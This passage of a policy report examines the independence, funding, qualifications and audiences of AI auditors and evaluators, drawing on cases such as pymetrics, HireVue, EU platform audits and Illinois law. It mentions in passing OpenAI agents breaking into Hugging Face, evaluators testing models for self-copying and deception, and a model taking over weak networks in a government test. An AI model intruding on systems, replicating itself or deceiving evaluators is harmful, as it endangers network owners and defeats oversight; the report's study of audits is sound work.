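The second company, pymetrics, has job applicants play games and recommends those who play like an employer's best staff. It let researchers from Northeastern University inspect its source code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the researchers tried to protect their independence. They considered working unpaid, but thought this would exclude auditors without other income and exploit graduate students. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant, in full, before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers kept their tests secret from the company, gave it 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed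 it publicly, and had the final say over the text. They also published the contract and budget.

They had less freedom in choosing their questions. They agreed beforehand not to challenge pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths guideline as its measure of fairness, and not to look at combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. Within those limits, the researchers tested the system seriously, feeding it manipulated data to see whether it would release a biased model without detecting the bias. It never did. They found nothing in the code to stop an employee from skipping the bias test, but judged that a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee were reasonable protection.

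Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported that pymetrics had passed their audit. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* gives the full results except for one section, which the researchers removed at the company's request because it described proprietary methods. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the later academic paper, though the researchers say these employees did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

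Raji and colleagues object that pymetrics had helped to frame the questions, and later evidence supports them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions that used pymetrics' software and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to models with this problem. The audit could still have been entirely correct, because it examined whether pymetrics tested its models properly before use, on data from past players, and did not cover the company's checks on models already in use. But an applicant who had heard only that pymetrics "passed" would have been badly informed.

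The table compares these audits with the outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

| | ORCAA on HireVue | Northeastern University on pymetrics | METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money | HireVue hired the auditor | Grant from pymetrics, paid before the findings | No payment, but about $400,000 of free credits |
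| Questions | One use of the software, which HireVue chose with the auditor's advice | Five, within limits agreed with pymetrics | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | HireVue released the report | Auditors had the final say, except over confidential material | Investigators published, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation | None described | A contractual right to publish bad results | None described; OpenAI controls future access |

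In all three cases, the audited company had a say in the audit's scope. The pymetrics contract probably separated the auditors' payment from their results best of the three, but that did little to address questions the audit left out.

### Consent, payment and AEF-1

Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial face-analysis programs without an invitation because the programs were on sale. A frontier evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or inspect any training records, but it can refuse the developer's money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports METR's statement that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Evaluators in general rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

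Refusing payment from developers only partly secures an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator still needs access to their next models. It may also come to depend on a few donors, who have their own views about AI.

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, is a recommended baseline for agreements between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment to evaluators must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators should also be free to choose what they measure, how they draw out a model's abilities, and what counts as success or failure.

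These terms cover money and the choice of methods. A developer can accept them and still decide a great deal, as OpenAI does when it approves which employees Apollo may interview. It is also unclear how widely the standard applies. In their account of the forum, Brundage and colleagues name its founders, including Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, but do not say which evaluators or developers have adopted AEF-1. Even a founder may not get the forum's terms into every contract, since the developer has to agree to them too.

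### Softened findings and personal ties

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI evaluators, thinks evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access already affects what they say. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she says evaluators have told her "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, and she doesn't identify a finding that anyone softened. But a paper by Brundage and colleagues, whose contributors include staff at METR and Apollo, describes the same pressure.

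METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator five months after METR had publicly criticised one of its reports. But this one case can't show how other developers would respond to criticism, or how a company would treat a smaller evaluator that it could more easily replace. Outsiders also can't know how much evaluators chose to leave out of their reports.

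Some critics also say evaluators, including people at METR, are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too closely tied to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left for METR.

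METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People in AI companies and safety groups say that the field has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to testing those developers' models.

Ties to a company might make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI could kill everyone might make the same evaluator too quick to see danger. Disclosing and limiting financial interests helps with the first problem. The second is harder, since anyone who knows enough about catastrophic risk to test for it probably has an opinion about it. Having evaluators with different views examine the same evidence would help more than looking for people with no views.

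The reply about Christiano's timing is reasonable on payment and formal authority, but readers of the investigation may still want to know about the relationship. The field's small size explains why such ties are common and is also a good reason for evaluators to declare them.

### The comparison with credit ratings

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe they were. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency employee thought a security didn't deserve AAA, the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years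 later and never threatened an agency's survival, so ratings stopped matching the real risks.

New York's bias audits are arranged much like credit ratings, since the employer or software vendor can choose and pay the auditor. But the city's formula is fixed, so the auditor has less room to favor a client than a rating agency had when it judged the chance of default. Most of the auditor's remaining discretion is in choosing the data, such as whose records to pool.

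The comparison currently fits frontier evaluation less well. METR doesn't take the developers' money, and evaluators don't usually issue a simple grade that a developer needs before it can sell a model. A developer that dislikes strict evaluators can often go without an evaluator instead of finding a lenient one.

If governments rewarded certification, developers would have a reason to look for the fastest and cheapest certifier. Scholl was criticising a proposal of this kind from the non-profit Fathom, under which the government would license private verification organisations and certified developers would get partial protection from liability. The government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, but Scholl points out that the rating agencies had government certification too.

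AI audits could turn out worse than credit ratings because the people who rely on them may have less reason to want accuracy. An investor who relies on a bad rating loses money, but Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would be happy with a lenient audit because they would not bear all of the harm.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. According to Brundage and colleagues, independence rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as too much to earn from one client. An audit firm that worked only for five developers and charged them equally would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need ten equal-paying clients to bring the share down to 10%.

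### Pooled funds, assignment and oversight

Studies of inspections in other fields give better evidence about payment than the comparison with 2008. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government instead of by the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspectors choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. None of these studies concerned AI, and Raji and colleagues caution that a single safeguard may work only in combination with others.

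A pooled fund would copy the arrangement in the trial. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling. A fund handles payment well, but a company could still refuse to let in an assessor it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would struggle to impose sanctions on a company that could leave.

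A regulator could instead assign the auditor and require access. Companies could then no longer search for a lenient auditor, and reformers proposed random assignment for credit ratings for the same reason. Scholl objects that assignment removes the reward for being a better auditor if good and bad auditors get the same share of the work. A regulator could partly meet this objection by giving more work to auditors whose findings had held up, though this would work badly for predictions of catastrophe. Assignment would also make auditors depend on the government. Given what some White House officials think of the existing evaluators, a regulator might choose auditors for their politics.

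Cooling-off periods would address personal ties by requiring people to wait between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. Frontier AI has so few specialists that a long wait could exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, but former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly.

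Rotating auditors is meant to keep them from becoming too familiar with the company, but the evidence for it is mixed. A new auditor may notice what the last one had stopped seeing, but needs time to learn how the company works.

An oversight board would examine auditors' work. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work and some of the weaker ones left the market. A similar board for AI could set rules on conflicts of interest, inspect audits, and ban auditors who break the rules. The board wouldn't change who pays auditors, but it would give them a reason to resist pressure from clients. It would need detailed standards to inspect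 against, and Raji and colleagues warn that overly detailed ones encourage auditors to treat the audit as a checklist.

The most useful arrangement for frontier audits is probably for a fund to pay the auditor, someone other than the developer to choose the auditor, and the law to give the auditor a right of access. Without that right, the developer can still decide who gets access. Existing law may already provide part of this, since several statutes now define an independent auditor.

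A researcher who scrapes a website without permission needs protection from lawsuits, which pooled funds and cooling-off periods would do little to provide. Brundage and colleagues call for "safe harbors", which would legally protect good-faith research if the researcher follows established practice. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when an auditor has immunity, and that auditors who sold a company's data to a competitor could lose their credentials. Tying protection to credentials would make researchers who now work without permission less independent, because whoever grants the credentials could also refuse them.

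## Auditor qualifications

An auditor can be fully independent and still not know enough to find the problem. Suppose a developer's safety policy says that it tests every model for hacking ability before its staff start using it. An accountant would ask for a list of the company's models, check that the list was complete, and compare the date of each model's test with the date staff first used it. This could expose a model that nobody had tested. A specialist in AI evaluation would ask whether the tests were any good. An accountant might not see, for example, why it matters that AISI capped the number of tokens in its test of Mythos Preview.

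A hiring auditor needs enough statistics to tell a real gap between groups from a chance one, and enough civil-rights law to know which gap to look for. An auditor unfamiliar with *Connecticut v. Teal* might report only the final hiring rates and miss an unlawful test earlier in the process. The auditor also has to find out what the process is like for applicants, as ORCAA did in part through its interviews for the HireVue audit.

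### Certificates for companies and auditors

Auditors can show competence with a certificate. In July 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that certify other organisations. It adds rules on AI to an older general standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025). A company first sets up an AI management system, which is its policies and procedures for developing or using AI. A certification body then checks that system against ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body can check the certification body against ISO/IEC 42006.

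BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, says certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. The standard also covers conflicts of interest, outside experts and the withdrawal of certificates. ISO/IEC (2025) devotes 14 of its 31 pages to calculating how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a very short audit.

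IEC (2025) classes this certification as third-party conformity assessment and applies it to organisations that provide, develop or use AI. A frontier developer or an employer with a screening tool could therefore get a certificate and say that an outside body had checked how it manages AI. Because the certifier judged only a management system, the certificate wouldn't show that the employer's tool treats men and women equally or that the developer's model can't break into a company's network.

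Individuals can instead take an exam for Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), a credential from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam's 90 questions concern governance and risk, 46% AI operations, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. ISACA also lists 23 skills that the exam tests, such as evaluating a company's incident management. One of these skills mentions bias, as something to consider in a model's input data. The list includes compliance with legal requirements but doesn't mention discrimination law or testing for dangerous capabilities.

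Only people who are already auditors or accountants can get this credential. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* names three qualifying credentials, for information systems auditors, internal auditors and certified public accountants, and announces six more. A METR researcher or civil-rights lawyer without one of these can't qualify, however much they know about models or discrimination. Holders renew every three years through continuing education and never have to retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. Three years is a long time in a field where models took about one year to go from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges to passing most of them.

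### Evaluation labs

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and government institutes such as AISI have earned their reputations through published technical work. Readers can judge AISI by its account of the Mythos Preview test, and METR by its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Such work is better evidence of an evaluator's ability to draw out a model's best performance than an exam result is.

Reputation is harder to use as a minimum requirement. A new evaluator can't show that it is good at examining unreleased models until a developer lets it examine one, so developers partly decide who becomes an expert. Evaluators also have limited capacity, with only six people each on METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

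Evaluators' interests also affect what they look for. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) compares METR and Apollo with a product called Fiddler Auditor. METR tested whether models could survive and copy themselves on their own, and Apollo looked for deception, while Fiddler Auditor tests models with principles such as fairness and privacy in mind. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, who wrote the paper, worry that auditors will interpret a law's broad terms to fit their own priorities. A lab that excels at testing for deception may also not be able to audit a hiring process, where the evidence is mostly in an employer's records.

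### The skills mismatch in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Starting in 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports an objection from TechNet, an industry group, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said legislators had looked into this and were satisfied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting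 firms.

After the law was signed, James and Chase Malackowski argued in an article carried by The Korea Times that neither accounting firms nor evaluation labs were ready. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated set of controls, which is what the law requires. The Malackowskis expect these firms to hire AI specialists easily but to struggle to combine the specialists' work with an assurance method that meets auditing standards. Evaluation labs have the technical knowledge, but they test models and don't attest to compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers they would audit. The Malackowskis co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if readers agreed that the field needs new firms.

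They are mostly right about the accountants but overstate the case against the labs. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to attestation than a hacking test is. The reviews still don't meet what Illinois requires, because METR judged whether an argument about risk was sound, while the state's auditors must judge whether a company followed its own plan.

As the Malackowskis describe it, the law forbids an auditor from sharing a financial interest with the developer. They also say it forbids labs' research relationships with developers, but a lab can do research with a company without taking its money, as METR says it does. It is less clear whether free use of a developer's models, which the investigators of the Hugging Face breach accepted from OpenAI, counts as a shared financial interest.

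The law's test of competence is loose. According to the Malackowskis, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently meet the last condition by having worked with such experts. The law requires no licence or certificate, so it relies on neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor ISACA's exam, and no board can discipline a careless auditor. The Malackowskis mention no requirement to know discrimination law. That omission is reasonable in a law about catastrophic risk, but an auditor who qualifies in Illinois may therefore be unqualified to audit a hiring tool.

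They consider the lack of a profession normal, because someone always finds a way to measure a new technology before a profession forms around the measurement. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. The order isn't as fixed as they claim, because a profession can help to create the demand for its own services. Terzis and colleagues point out that founders of firms that became part of Deloitte and PwC helped to write an 1868 British law requiring railways to use a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised.

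### What accounting firms did under the Digital Services Act

Europe has already tried using accounting firms to audit online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to commission an independent audit each year, and auditors must have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. Before the first reports appeared, Terzis and colleagues argued that the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were well placed to dominate this work. These firms had nearly all the largest companies as clients. The EU also added a sentence to the final version of its audit rules confirming that a firm may audit a platform under the Act even if it audits the platform's accounts.

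Terzis and colleagues expected the audit firms to hire subcontractors for knowledge they lacked, such as how an algorithm works or might affect fundamental rights. They doubted that a subcontractor's criticism would always reach the final report. Lead auditors already struggle to supervise auditors in other countries who check part of a multinational's accounts, even though both do the same kind of work. Supervising an expert in recommender systems would be harder.

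The prediction about who would do the work was right for the four platforms that Solarova and colleagues studied. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. All the reports cover August 2023 to June 2024, but the auditors checked the same legal duties in very different ways:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
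| Protect minors | Said YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty, because the European Commission had proceedings under way |
| Keep sensitive data out of ad targeting | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords |

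None of the checks on advertising could show whether a platform reached the same people indirectly. A company can avoid the word "diabetes" and still aim an advertisement at people who watch videos about insulin. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical, although these are different services.

KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not assess something, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims that EY's public report did not support with statistics. KPMG was arguably following the accountants' standard more faithfully, since a practitioner without enough evidence should not express a confident opinion. If platforms notice that admitting such limits leads to worse results, they have a reason to prefer auditors who are less frank about them.

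These reports don't prove that the accountants lacked technical skill. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests. The law is also vague. It forbids a platform from showing profile-based advertisements to users it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, without defining the phrase. A machine-learning expert on EY's team couldn't have settled its meaning, but would probably have asked how often YouTube mistook a child for an adult.

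Solarova and colleagues propose sock puppet audits that would test this directly. In their example, the invented users are aged 14 to 17 or 18 to 25 and have the same interests. They watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor counts the advertisements that match each account's interests. If the younger accounts don't see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the older ones, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

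That conclusion is premature because a small study can miss a real difference, and a platform can match an advertisement to the video on the screen without profiling anyone. Designing the test therefore takes statistical skill as well as programming. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that such audits are hard to replicate and can't cover a company's security or internal policies, so they want the audits to supplement the accountants' work.

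### Accreditation, consortia and a standards board

Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties. A separate body with government-approved standards could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would fill gaps in Illinois, where nobody admits auditors to the profession or removes them from it. It would also suit the labs better than ISACA's exam, provided candidates don't need an accounting qualification first.

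Civil-rights law could be one of the specialties, but someone would have to add it, because Brundage and colleagues ask for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Lived experience, such as having lost benefits because of an algorithm's mistake, is hard to certify because no exam can test it and one person's experience can't represent everyone's.

Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting for audits that need a wider range of skills than one firm has. In Illinois, an accounting firm could check the records and sign the report while an evaluation lab judged the developer's tests. For a hiring tool, the team could add a discrimination lawyer and people who have applied for jobs through the software. Combining organisations this way is probably the quickest remedy because they already exist, but the firm that signs could still ignore what the others found.

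The EU's rules offer some protection against that by requiring an audit report to give details of the staff responsible and include the contract between the auditor and the platform. Terzis and colleagues want regulators to use this information to question the mix of disciplines on a team. For example, a regulator could ask why a team assessing risks to fundamental rights had nobody who knew the relevant law. An audit contract could also let each specialist publish a dissent.

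The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, judge which skills an auditor needs. Ofcom can order a "skilled person's report" on an online platform, and either names the skilled person or approves the platform's choice. It can therefore choose a child psychologist for one case and a cryptographer for another. This works only if Ofcom knows which skills it needs. Ofcom also intends to reserve the power for more serious cases, so these reports would be a slow way to build a profession of auditors.

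Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, concentrate on how auditors should work. They argue that any fixed standard soon goes out of date. In early 2023, for example, programs such as AutoGPT began to chain together many uses of a language model to pursue plans with several steps. Developers had assumed that a model that only produced text couldn't do this, and their internal audits had not tested for it. A permanent board would keep revising the audit standards. It would also have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, which US aviation assessments judge partly by asking employees.

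A standards board and an accreditation programme would complement each other, because an accreditor needs a description of good work to judge candidates against. The board also gives affected people more influence than the other proposals do. Manheim and colleagues want developers, auditors, governments and the public to take part continuously, so someone wrongly accused by a welfare algorithm could help decide what every auditor must check.

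But a place in the process doesn't guarantee influence. The forensic standard for DNA software came out of a process with the same aim and was still too permissive. Technical experts can easily dominate such meetings, because they write the drafts and others may not see what a word like "consider" allows. People with lived experience would need to be paid for their time, to have their own technical and legal advisers, and to hold enough votes to block a standard that didn't address the harm they had described.

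## Whom an audit serves

Someone has to decide whom an audit report is for. Accountants call the people who rely on a report its intended users, and judge what matters by the decisions those people have to make. People can also benefit from an audit without being its users. Airline passengers, for example, are safer because someone inspected the aircraft, although they never read the inspector's report.

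An AI audit can have many users:

| User | Decision they face | What they need in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People the system has judged | Whether to complain, appeal or sue | Results for people like them at the organisation that judged them, and how to challenge a decision |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate or penalise | Findings on each legal duty, with the evidence |
| Business customers | Whether to buy the system and how to use it | The version and settings tested, known weaknesses, and uses the auditor did not examine |
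| Insurers | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | The likely size and frequency of losses, in a form they can compare between companies |
| Investors | Whether to put in money | Problems that could lead to lawsuits, delays or lost sales |
| The public | Whether to accept the technology or demand stricter rules | A plain conclusion, how sure the auditor is, and what the company removed |
| The developer | What to fix | Full technical detail, including how to reproduce each failure |

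These needs can conflict. A developer needs the exact requests that got past a model's safeguards, but publishing them would help attackers. A vendor's customers may be satisfied with a hiring tool's average results, but a rejected applicant needs the figures for the employer that rejected her. An audit in New York can leave those figures out if it pools data from several employers.

### Confidence for buyers, investors and insurers

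Brundage and colleagues give making AI safer as one of two main reasons for auditing frontier developers. Outsiders can challenge a company's groupthink and have no commercial interest in an early release, and an auditor who works with several developers can spread good practice among them. British and American government testers have already found problems that developers fixed before release.

The other reason is to give people enough confidence to invest in AI and use it. A bank that wanted to adopt a model could rely on a shared audit instead of doing its own investigation. Careful developers would be less likely to lose contracts to rivals that make the same claims but spend less on safety. Insurers, some of whom now exclude harm from AI altogether, would have better data for setting prices. As an example, the paper cites a proposed standard from the AI Underwriting Company, where two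 of the paper's contributors work.

Audits could also protect buyers in court. The law has not settled how careful a business must be when it adopts a frontier model, so Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to help the business show that it took reasonable care. But the same audit would weaken a negligence claim by someone the model had harmed. There is a similar conflict over legal protection for audited developers in California.

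Under the proposal, outsiders would get only a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. Before the auditor finished, the company could correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and arbitrators could settle disputes over redactions.

A summary like this might be enough for a bank comparing two developers, but it would be much less useful to someone trying to show that the auditor had overlooked a harm they suffered. The proposal also describes a right for the company to comment on the draft, but no such right for that person.

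### A survey of algorithm auditors

Algorithmic-accountability groups put the people a system affects first, at least in principle. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied what auditors do in practice. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or related work, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit.

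Eighty-two percent of respondents said the law should require companies to disclose at least some audit results, though they were divided over whether that meant everything or only key figures. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and only four to results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented disclosure. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, said she couldn't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

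Publishing doesn't seem to harm an auditor's reputation. Everyone whom more than one respondent named as among the best in the field, including Raji and Buolamwini, had published at least one audit. This evidence is limited because people can only admire work they have seen.

Of 46 auditors, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two supplied documents showing they had done so. An internal auditor at a social media company described "feel-good moments" in design workshops that had never led to a change in a model or its data. Auditors often had little power over what happened after an audit. Of 43 auditors, 28 had no commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

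The survey is old, and most of its respondents were in the United States. It focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-run audits, so it may understate how often affected people take part. Confidentiality agreements could also have stopped some auditors from proving that they had consulted anyone.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
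2. Tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main findings so that others can review them.
4. Include real-world harm in audits, with a standard way for people to report it and for companies to respond.
5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

Someone who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to look for an audit of it, so the other reforms depend partly on notifying people. Respondents ranked notification second among 13 possible priorities for regulation, after mandatory audits. Accreditation was among the least popular, and the researchers warned that it could shut out journalists, community groups and independent researchers.

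### Audit-washing at HireVue

The German Marshall Fund uses "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", for cases in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance and the company gets credit for work it hasn't done.

One well-documented example is HireVue's 2020 audit, in which ORCAA, O'Neil's firm, examined only one use of the company's software. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the favourable conclusion and claimed in the headline that it "leads the industry" in transparent and ethical AI. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged that the company had misrepresented the audit, and suggested that under clear standards the work might count only as a case study or a review. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into "marketing collateral".

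HireVue disputes this, and the audit did lead the company to change how it scored very short answers, so the publicity was more misleading than the auditors' work. Customers got a reassuring sentence about the audit, but job candidates had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to learn how little it covered.

The auditor's statement that Brundage and colleagues propose would have helped here. ORCAA could have refused to call the announcement fair until HireVue stated the audit's limits alongside its conclusion. Candidates would have had a more accurate summary, but they still could not have checked the findings.

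### The AI Now Institute's critique

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks that audits in general risk serving companies better than the people they are supposed to protect. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has agreed which harms an AI audit should look for, so a company or its auditor can concentrate on the least threatening ones.
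2. Audits require procedures and documents instead of forbidding anything, so a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business.
3. Finding the remaining harms is left to researchers and affected communities, who have the fewest resources and may need the company's permission to see its data.
4. Meanwhile, audits make companies look responsible and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as outright prohibitions.

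AI Now Institute staff say the industry is comfortable with this approach, and point to auditing tools and programmes that Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have launched. They also quote a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who told a congressional hearing in 2022 that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Terzis and colleagues similarly think traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital largely drive the field.

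The institute doesn't think it is enough to invite affected people to take part. Taking part places a further burden on people who may already have been harmed, and a company can present their attendance as democratic control even if they can't stop the project.

A narrow audit can miss racial bias. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The system predicted how much each patient would cost, and an auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have passed it. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7%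 to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective, who controls the system, who suffers from its errors, and who can contest its decisions. They note that the EU's AI Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups in impact assessments only "where appropriate".

The same case also supports auditing. Outside researchers discovered the problem in 2019 by comparing patients' scores with their health. No single patient could have done that, because one decision can't reveal a gap between groups. Suppose hiring software selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. It rejects 80 of every 100 applicants from group B, but would have rejected only 70 at group A's rate. The ten or so who lost out because of the gap can't tell that it was the reason. Brookings similarly points out that people who sue for discrimination often need data on many other candidates.

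AI Now accepts much of this. It calls outside audits such as Gender Shades "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" and wants legal protection for independent researchers and money for communities to document harm. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise treats audits by researchers and civil society as vital. AI Now also favors inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has broken a specific rule, as Australia's competition regulator did with the travel website Trivago's algorithms.

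The need for evidence is a good reason to keep audits, but it doesn't justify making them the main form of regulation. A legislature can ban facial recognition at protests without first measuring its error rates. The claim that audits keep such bans from passing is harder to judge, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without audits. Making companies pay for their own audits, as Illinois does with large developers, removes part of the burden on affected people, but they would still need a published result and often a lawyer to make use of it.

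### Catastrophic risk and the public

Advocates of frontier audits can argue that nobody needs to ask whom these audits serve. An engineered epidemic could kill anyone, so everyone benefits from an audit that makes such an epidemic less likely, and no group has a special claim to be consulted.

People exposed to a danger benefit from an audit of it if someone acts on the findings, but their exposure doesn't make them intended users of the report. Airline passengers can leave safety reports to others because a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Whether the public can rely on a frontier audit in the same way depends on who can read it, contest it and obtain a remedy.

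Most people would read only a summary and couldn't judge whether the developer had good reasons for what it removed. They could criticise the published conclusion, but without the evidence they would struggle to show it was wrong, and neither the auditor nor the developer would have to reply.

The lack of a remedy is a bigger problem. A rejected job applicant can ask a court to make the employer change its practice, but before a catastrophe, a person can rarely show that a developer's risk-taking has injured them. Afterwards, a court can't bring back the dead, and damages of hundreds of billions of dollars might exceed what the developer could pay. For a catastrophic risk, the remedy that matters is for someone to delay or change the release before the harm occurs.

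Publishing a critical audit doesn't guarantee that the company will act on it. In 2020 outside auditors published a report on civil rights at Facebook, which had commissioned it under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund uses the audit, which was not explicitly about algorithms, to show what happens when nobody can enforce a finding. A frontier developer could similarly reject an auditor's call to delay a model.

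The people included in "everyone" are also not equally exposed to harm. A model that can take over weakly defended networks, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's test, is a greater threat to a small clinic with no security staff than to a large bank. Brundage and colleagues also list emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine. The victims of those harms and their families can be identified, and they could tell an auditor what to look for.

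Appointing a representative to read the full report in confidence could give the public more influence. The representative could comment on the draft, as the company does, pass on evidence from people who had reported harm, and require the auditor to publish a reply. A regulator would still need the power to delay a release, because a developer could otherwise ignore the representative, as Facebook ignored some of its auditors' advice.

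## How laws define an AI audit

Facebook could reject some of its civil-rights auditors' proposals because no law required it to accept them. Several laws now require or regulate AI audits, but they differ widely on what the auditor examines, what standard applies, and who learns the result.

### New York City's bias audit

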